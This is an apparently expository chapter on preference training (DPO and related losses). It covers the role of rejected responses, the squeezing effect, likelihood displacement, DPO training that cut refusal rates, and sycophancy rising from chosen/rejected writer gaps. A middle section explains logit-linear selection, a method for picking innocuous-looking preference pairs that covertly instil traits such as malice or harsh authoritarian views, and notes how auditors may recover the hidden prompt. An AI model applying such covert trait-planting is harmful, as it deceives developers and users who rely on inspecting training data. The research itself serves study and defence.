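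About half of the DPO data came from a recipe based on the delta learning hypothesis. In this recipe, a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen response, and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same texts, so the difference must have come from which responses were labeled as chosen.

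They also trained on the chosen responses with SFT, and sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. Six other preference objectives raised it at least as much as DPO did. This agrees with the toy model, in which SFT moves the model towards the writer of the chosen responses, while training on pairs moves it along the line from one writer to the other, possibly past both. The SFT run is an imperfect positive-only control because it also lacked DPO's reference model and weighting. But together with the swapped-label result, it is good evidence that the rejected responses contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

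The data contained hardly anything a reader would call sycophantic. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the chosen responses were not more agreeable on average. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy did not reduce the model's sycophancy. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, and the full effect required at least 75,000 pairs.

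The content of the signal is less clear. Across 15 further models trained on pairs from different writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. But larger models were often more sycophantic, so this ratio partly measures the gap in size and ability. The trained models may have learned to resemble a more capable model and picked up sycophancy along with its other traits.

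### Selecting pairs for a hidden trait

If many small differences can add up to a trait by accident, someone could also choose pairs so that they do. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a method for this called logit-linear selection. It starts from an ordinary preference dataset and a hidden system prompt $h$ that describes the desired trait, such as loving owls, and then proceeds as follows:

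1. A teacher model computes the log-probability of both responses in each pair, once with the hidden prompt and once without it.
2. Each pair gets a score for how much the hidden prompt raises the teacher's preference for the chosen response:

$$\Delta = \bigl[\log \pi_T(y^+ \mid x, h) - \log \pi_T(y^- \mid x, h)\bigr] - \bigl[\log \pi_T(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y^- \mid x)\bigr]$$

3. The researchers remove the pairs that openly relate to the trait and keep the highest-scoring ones from the rest.
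4. They train a student model on those pairs with DPO, without the hidden prompt.

Suppose the hidden owl prompt raises the teacher's log-probability for a chosen answer about tax forms from −60 to −58, and for the rejected answer from −62 to −61.5. The score is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Neither answer mentions owls, but the prompt still raises the log-probability of the chosen one more.

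Aden-Ali and colleagues explain why this works with a hypothesis about the log-probabilities of language models. Each system prompt corresponds to a vector $\phi(h)$ and each prompt with its response to a vector $\psi(x,y)$, both with around 10,000 dimensions, such that $\log \pi(y \mid x, h) \approx \langle \phi(h), \psi(x,y) \rangle$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$\Delta \approx \bigl\langle \phi(h) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-) \bigr\rangle$$

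where $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt. The vector on the left is the direction in which the hidden prompt moves the model, and the one on the right is the difference between the two responses. A high score means that the two point in a similar direction. Each pair points only weakly towards the trait, but the selected pairs all do so, and their contributions add up while the unrelated parts tend to cancel.

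The rejected responses matter in this account. In principle, the same selection works on SFT data, using the vector of a single response. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to be less effective there because the responses in an SFT dataset all point towards the behaviour the dataset was built to teach. The differences within preference pairs are more varied, so more of them point towards an unrelated trait. Testing this explanation would require a comparison with SFT on the same selected responses.

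The traits can be quite obvious. In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, describes experiments that kept the top tenth of Tülu 2.5, a standard preference dataset. Student models trained on English-only pairs answered in another language. When asked about budgeting, a student trained on pairs that never mentioned elephants warned of "the elephant in the bushes". A hidden prompt about an evil ruler produced a student that recommended punishing dissent harshly.

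Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, independently repeated the method and tested whether the trait crosses between model families. They cut every response to its first 20 tokens, then used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. They then trained OLMo-2-1B and four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Pairs selected for sycophancy or malice increased that trait compared with both the untrained models and models trained on random pairs, and the effect carried over to the other families.

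Hu and colleagues could also often recover the hidden prompt from the data. They searched for a system prompt under which an untrained model would fit the selected pairs, then asked another model to guess from that prompt what the training would do. For sycophancy, they ran the search three times on each of the five models. Nine of the 15 recovered prompts led to a correct guess at least 80% of the time, including at least one for every model. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never did. An auditor may therefore be able to find a trait this way that they would miss by reading the pairs.

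How well the method works depends on the dataset, however. Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect on Tülu 2.5, but with the pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random ones. They suggest that the signal was already present throughout those pairs, so selection would add little.

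### Hidden traits in preference labels

In all these cases, the text of the responses could have carried the trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judge's choices alone could carry it. A neutral model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five continuations for each number sequence. A second copy judged them under a system prompt that said it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each sequence, the chosen response was the continuation whose probability this prompt raised most, and the rejected response was the one whose probability it raised least.

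They then trained the neutral model in four ways. Two used SFT, on either the chosen continuations or, in the swapped version, the rejected ones. The other two used DPO, on the pairs with either normal or swapped labels. The table compares the model's preference for the animal in multiple-choice questions with that of a control whose judge had no favourite.

| Animal | SFT, normal | SFT, swapped | DPO, normal | DPO, swapped |
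| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

The preference moved in the expected direction in every condition. The gap between normal and swapped training was about 11 times as large with DPO as with SFT for cats and about 6 times as large for lions, but almost the same for pandas. DPO used up to 30,000 examples and SFT only up to 10,000, so the larger effect may not come from the rejected continuations. The SFT results do show that a judge's bias can transfer without negative examples.

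Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as a channel of one bit per pair. The judge in this experiment had more influence than that, because it picked the best and worst of five continuations, a choice with 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The experiment also used the judge's exact probabilities, which a judge that only writes its verdict does not provide. When they asked the judge to state which of two continuations it preferred, the effects were weak and often in the wrong direction. With the cat-loving system prompt on an otherwise unmodified judge, the model trained on swapped labels showed a stronger preference for cats than the normally trained one on every question.

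*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar effect in GRPO, where a score that is the same for every answer in a group also cancels. Two small models wrote numbers or invented syllables, and judges with a favourite animal scored the text. There was a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals. The shift disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites. The effects were small, and a typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%.

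They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, whereas Hu and colleagues did detect transfer between families using selected preference pairs. The kind of text may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that hidden traits can cross between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Prompts in a general preference dataset cover such a range, unlike requests for numbers or invented syllables.

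## What happens to probability when a response is pushed down

The difference between the two responses in a preference pair sets the direction of the model's update, but the update also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair. When the rejected response loses probability, that probability must go to other responses, often ones that are neither the chosen response nor similar to it.

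### One downward step

Take a single position in a response, where token $j$ has logit $z_j$ and probability $p_j$. To push down token $y$ with the reversed SFT loss, training minimises $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of this loss is $1 - p_y$ with respect to $z_y$ and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit $z_j$. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient therefore gives

$$z_y \;\to\; z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_j \;\to\; z_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

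Every other logit rises, but the likeliest tokens rise most. After the softmax, the new probabilities are

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\, e^{\eta p_j}}{Z}, \qquad p_y' = \frac{p_y\, e^{-\eta(1-p_y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators. Suppose there are four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\eta = 1$. The table shows the result of pushing down the least likely token, D, and for comparison the result of pushing down the favourite, A.

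| Token | Before | Logit change, pushing down D | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees only 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.103. The rest comes from B and C, even though neither was marked as wrong. Here $Z$ is about 1.76, so a token gains only if $e^{p_j}$ is larger than 1.76, which requires a probability above 0.56. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the alternatives, as one would expect.

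Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the penalised token $y$ always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others gain equally, but if one of the others dominates, it alone gains. For a small step, a token other than $y$ gains if its probability exceeds $\sum_k p_k^2 - p_y$. This threshold is high when the distribution is concentrated and $y$ is already unlikely.

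Penalising a very unlikely answer therefore has much the same effect as rewarding the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. An SFT step on A with the same $\eta$ would have given probabilities of 0.787, 0.136, 0.069 and 0.008, nearly the same as those produced by pushing down D.

### Squeezing in preference training

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. During training, they measured the probability of many other responses to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these responses became less likely during DPO.

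Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by adding up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than the chosen responses had risen during SFT, from −130 to −90. The probability had gone to the tokens that were already most probable. They suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

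Off-policy data make squeezing more likely, because the model would seldom have written the rejected responses itself. DPO's weight does little to prevent this, since every pair starts with a weight of one half, even if its rejected response already has almost no probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes unstable training to such "easy negatives", whose gradients the weight often doesn't reduce enough.

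One counterintuitive remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland trained Qwen1.5-1.8B with SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model to the ordinary one in 47% of comparisons. After both models had four epochs of identical DPO, ChatGPT preferred it in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. After six epochs, these rates fell to 67% and 54%. The rejected responses in this dataset were mostly reasonable answers, so imitating them first did little harm, but it would be riskier with harmful responses.

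### Why the chosen response can fall too

Squeezing at a single position can't explain likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response itself falls. Suppose each response in a DPO pair is a single token. Pushing the chosen token up lowers the logit of every token outside the pair in proportion to that token's probability, and pushing the rejected token down raises it by the same amount. These changes cancel, which is why the push on Melbourne was zero in the Australian example. Only the chosen logit rises and only the rejected one falls, so the chosen token's probability must rise.

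This holds only if training can change each logit separately. In a real network the logits share parameters. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this sharing is enough to reverse the result. Their prompts stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was a single token. After a round of SFT on the chosen answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten random prompts. The table gives the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability during training.

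| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

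Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, as in the first row, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Displacement does not require any of the causes given in earlier work, which were limited model capacity, the interaction of many examples or tokens, and the SFT stage. It occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and models that skipped SFT behaved similarly.

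A model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector $h$, and each token $j$ has its own vector $W_j$, called an unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two, $z_j = \langle W_j, h\rangle$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes every logit in proportion to $\langle W_j,\, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$.

In a toy version, the vectors have a single coordinate that runs from denial to assent, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, which points towards assent. A step of size one then changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If the probabilities were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" has increased its lead over "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. (Training also changes the unembeddings themselves, which favours the chosen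 token. The toy version leaves this out.)

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability tends to fall further when its vector aligns more closely with the rejected token's vector, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align more closely with the difference between the two. The vectors of two answers with similar meanings share most of their components. Subtracting one from the other removes those shared components, so the difference may point toward a meaning that neither answer has.

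For longer responses the hidden vectors matter as well, because the two responses create different contexts once their words diverge. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity that matters with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \| H^+ \|^2$$

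The first term approximates how much the penalty on the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one, and the second approximates how much training on the chosen response raises it. If $H^+ = (10, 0)$ and $H^- = (15, 0)$, the score is $150 - 100 = 50$, and the chosen response's probability should fall. If $H^- = (2, 12)$ instead, the score is $20 - 100 = -80$, and the probability should rise. A long rejected response tends to raise the score because nearly all hidden vectors in current models have positive inner products, so each additional token adds to the first term.

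They tested the score by training models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. Edit distance did not predict displacement. This helps reconcile the finding with the good results D'Oosterlinck and colleagues obtained from revised answers, because pairs can share much of their wording without being close in the sense that causes displacement. The best model from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also used a loss that specifies whether each response should rise or fall in probability.

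Tuan and Wang derive a related effect for words that appear in both responses. Treating the two contexts as similar, they find that DPO raises a shared word's probability in both responses while the rejected response is more probable, and lowers it in both once the chosen response is more probable. Two answers with many words in common can therefore both become less probable after the model has learned to rank them correctly.

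### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement is often harmless, since DPO improves many models despite it. But Razin and colleagues found a case where it worked against the goal of training. They trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one.

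The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Although the only goal of training was to increase refusals, DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new requests. As with "No" and "Never", the contrast between two refusals did not push the model toward refusing, and the lost probability went to harmful answers.

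Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. The models had written all of these responses themselves, so on-policy data do not prevent displacement, though they should reduce squeezing.

### A loss without a floor

Developers use the downward push on its own in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts, such as private records. The simplest method, called gradient ascent, applies the reversed SFT loss to those texts. As in the Sydney example, this loss has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing even when the model already gives the text almost no probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many such methods only flip the sign of the learning rate, and so lose the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent.

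*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget the biographies of some of 200 invented authors. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen those biographies, but then its general abilities dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the speed of gradient ascent, because each step can change the model's output by a constant amount even after the model has forgotten the text.

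Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the chosen response left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right)$$

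The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\sigma\bigl(\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$, which starts at one and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.54 once the log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.09 once it has fallen by 30. The model therefore drifts away from the reference model roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, rather than linearly. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches one and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

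NPO combined with ordinary training on the texts to be kept gave usable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. Training on the kept texts matters because the NPO loss itself does not protect neighbouring knowledge. The loss also does not control where the freed probability goes. In the four-token example, the first NPO step on D is identical to the one in the table, so it produces the same squeezing.

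### Corrections to the preference loss

DPO's loss has a lower bound of zero. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss approaches this bound whenever the rejected response's probability approaches zero, even if the chosen response doesn't improve. Several corrected losses try to prevent this. Below, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are DPO's implicit rewards, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for the chosen and rejected responses.

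The simplest correction adds an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The upward push on the chosen response then has the coefficient $\beta w + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the DPO part is at most a tenth of the SFT part, and it shrinks further as training continues. When Cho and colleagues trained a small model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss drove the chosen responses towards a probability of one and moved the model far from its reference.

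DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\bigl(r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+)\bigr)$$

When the penalty applies, the expression in brackets becomes $(1+\lambda)\,r^+ - r^-$, so the upward push is $1 + \lambda$ times the downward one. Otherwise the loss is the same as DPO's. The penalty discourages the chosen response's probability from falling but doesn't require it to rise, and in a toy experiment by Cho and colleagues the probability of one chosen response barely moved.

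Their own Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of the current and reference models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$, so pushing down the rejected response can reduce the loss only so far. Reducing it further requires raising the probability of the chosen response. For a single pair, if the loss never increases, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of its original probability.

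The bound also removes most of the negative gradient. Compared with DPO, the downward push has an extra factor of $\lambda\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{mix}}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.05 once the rejected response has become twenty times less likely. In a long response, very small changes to each token's probability are enough to produce that drop. From then on, Bounded-DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a changing weight.

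Cho and colleagues compared the losses on Qwen2.5 models using IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
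| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO is best in every column, but the margins are small. Each score comes from a single run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so its sampling error is nearly two points. The 0.5B model scored 23.03 on IFEval after SFT on the chosen responses, before any preference training. A longer SFT run would show how much of the later gain depends on the rejected responses, which might be very little for Bounded-DPO.

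In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) change how training pushes a response down. They start from mathematical pairs that differ in a single digit, such as "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7". Even if a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, the two responses differ by only 2.8 in log-probability. If both responses were equally likely under the reference model, DPO's weight on the pair at $\beta = 0.1$ has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43, so training keeps pushing the wrong response down.

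Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss needs no pairs. It works token by token, and the size of its push on a token's logit, apart from a division by the length of the response, is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y}\right| \propto \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_\theta & \text{if } \pi_\theta \geq \pi_{\text{ref}} \\[4pt] \pi_\theta\, \dfrac{1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } \pi_\theta < \pi_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

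where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's current and original probabilities. The push is greatest at the start and weakens whichever way the probability moves. If we ignore the division by length, the first BNF step on token D is again the one in the table. The second step pushes D's logit by only 0.21, compared with 0.92 for NPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and almost 1 for the reversed loss. BNF therefore limits squeezing by making it brief.

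Mao and colleagues tested whether this preserves older skills. The table gives length-corrected win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and accuracy on GSM8K. CPO is related to DPO but adds an SFT term.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
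| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
| CPO | 44.6 | 79.2 | 28.1 | 42.3 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 |

On Llama, BNF achieves about four fifths of DPO's gain on user requests and loses far less accuracy in mathematics. The SFT term in CPO prevents any loss in mathematics, but CPO gains less than BNF on user requests. On Mistral, BNF does better than DPO on user requests but worse on mathematics. On Gemma-2-9B, the two are nearly equal on both tests. BNF also worked when each prompt kept only one of its two responses, with Llama scoring 49.3% on Arena-Hard and 80.1% on GSM8K.

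Razin and colleagues removed the pairs most likely to cause displacement, without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than DPO with an added SFT term did on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. High scores mostly belonged to pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, so the filter largely kept pairs with one of each. A developer who knows which distinction matters might get much of the benefit by directly selecting pairs that show it.

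### Whether one-step effects last

These calculations describe a single step or the direction of movement at one moment. Over a whole run the model's favourites change, and in most methods an upward push accompanies every downward one. Wang and colleagues, in their study of negative learning, therefore doubt that squeezing explains what DPO or reinforcement learning does in the long run. They developed a test called endpoint probing:

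1. They train a model to the end and have it answer a set of held-out prompts, always taking the most probable token. These final answers are the endpoints.
2. They return to a checkpoint saved during training and compute the gradient of the endpoint loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} = -\mathbb{E} \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}} \mid x')$, where $x'$ is a held-out prompt.
3. At the same checkpoint they compute the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, separately for the part that raises probabilities and the part that lowers them.
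4. The score of each part is the inner product of the two gradients:

$$\delta(\mathcal{L}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

A positive score means a small step on that part would make the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the scores of the two parts sum to the score of the full loss. The scores matched the actual one-step changes almost perfectly for DPO and for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that is related to GRPO and gives each token its own advantage.

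| Method and prompts | Models | Upward part | Downward part | Full loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO, rephrased questions on the texts to forget | Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | none | towards endpoints | towards |
| DPO, familiar prompts | Pythia-2.8B | towards | no clear effect | towards |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | towards, later away | away, later towards | towards |
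| PPO, unfamiliar prompts | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B | towards | away | close to zero, slightly away |
| GRPO, held-out tool-use prompts | Gemma-4 E4B | towards | away | around zero |

NPO uses no positive examples, so only the downward push can determine where the model ends up. The score stayed positive throughout the 70 training steps. A purely negative loss can therefore move a model steadily towards particular answers, which is consistent with what others have found in reinforcement learning that uses only wrong answers.

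In DPO, when prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers, and pushing down the rejected ones did not. Wang and colleagues also tested unfamiliar prompts, which were requests for help from another dataset. On these, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected ones held it back, and later the reverse happened. They suggest that rejected responses may help DPO generalise to new prompts. The scores alone can't establish this, because the model's final answers aren't necessarily good.

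A negative score doesn't mean that a part is useless either. Removing the upward part late in DPO lowered the win rate, just as removing the downward part early had done. Wang and colleagues conclude that each part usefully restrains the other. Their improved version of DPO makes this harder to accept:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1 - \lambda_t)\, \mathcal{L}^+ + 2\lambda_t\, \mathcal{L}^-$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^+$ and $\mathcal{L}^-$ are the two parts of the loss, and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. This schedule also starts with little or no downward push, yet it beat ordinary DPO on average over three runs. Unlike the removal experiment, it doubles the upward part at the same time, so the drop in that experiment may have come from smaller updates rather than from removing a restraint. Both comparisons use win rates that are not corrected for length.

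PPO and GRPO showed no steady movement towards the endpoints. PPO's gradient was almost at right angles to the direction of the final answers, though it was not small. Its upward part pointed towards those answers and its downward part pointed away. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that penalties keep the model exploring alternatives. Some opposition is expected anyway, because the penalised answers are the model's own and probably resemble its final ones. Rescaling the downward part improved average scores in both methods, but the schedules they tried both weaken and strengthen it, so the gains do not establish one best strength.

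## Whether chosen or rejected responses drive the gains in preference tuning

Endpoint probing measures which way each half of a DPO update moves a model, but not whether the model gets better. A more direct approach is to change the quality of the chosen or rejected responses and compare benchmark scores. Two studies did this, both starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has had SFT but no preference training, and their findings seem to disagree. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and that the quality of the rejected ones matters little. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can improve from pairs in which even the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes.

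### The theory behind the case for chosen responses

Pan and colleagues first work out which model minimises the DPO loss if training runs to completion. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi^+$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi^-$. The best model is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

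They draw two conclusions from this. First, if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and the trained model reproduces $\pi^+$, so it cannot be better than the chosen responses. Second, making the rejected responses worse has little effect if it only changes how often they include things the chosen responses almost never include, because the ratio is close to zero there anyway.

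The first conclusion depends on $\beta$ being 1, but Pan and colleagues trained with 0.1. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are good, and 60% of the chosen ones are. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives good responses 60% of the time. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5 to the tenth power, and the model then gives good responses 98% of the time. Real training stops well before that point, but the formula allows the trained model's responses to be better on average than the chosen ones.

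Their second result concerns a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes a new rejected response at each step. It follows from three observations:

1. The DPO weight $\sigma(\hat r^- - \hat r^+)$ is roughly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(\hat r^- - \hat r^+)$ when the two implicit rewards are close.
2. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over a model's own samples is zero, so the constant $\tfrac12$ leaves only an SFT step on the chosen response, as in the first DPO update with random rejected responses.
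3. The rejected responses still contribute through their implicit rewards, and this contribution is exactly the gradient of a KL penalty.

Up to small corrections, training then minimises

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr) \right)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty has a coefficient of only 0.05. The approximation is good until the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by about 10 units relative to that of the rejected one. At that point the true weight is 0.27 and the approximate weight is 0.25. At 20 units the true weight is 0.12 and the approximate weight is zero.

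In this setting, a response counts as rejected because the current model wrote it, even if it is better than the chosen one. The result therefore means that unselected negatives add little more than a KL penalty. It doesn't show what negatives can add when they are selected for being bad.

### Varying one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them from best to worst with a reward model. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on different combinations of these responses. The table shows the results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 is a length-corrected win rate on user requests, and the last column averages it with scores for general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and truthfulness.

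| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Replacing the best chosen responses with low-ranked ones lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points. Replacing the worst rejected responses with high-ranked ones lowers it by only 2.9, although the reward model's average score changes more in that case (by 5.3, against 4.0). So the chosen responses clearly matter more here, but the rejected ones have some effect too. Pan and colleagues describe no consistent trend when they vary the rejected responses, yet on UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks fall at every step as those responses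 improve. There is no such pattern on a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, which has only 4,603 prompts.

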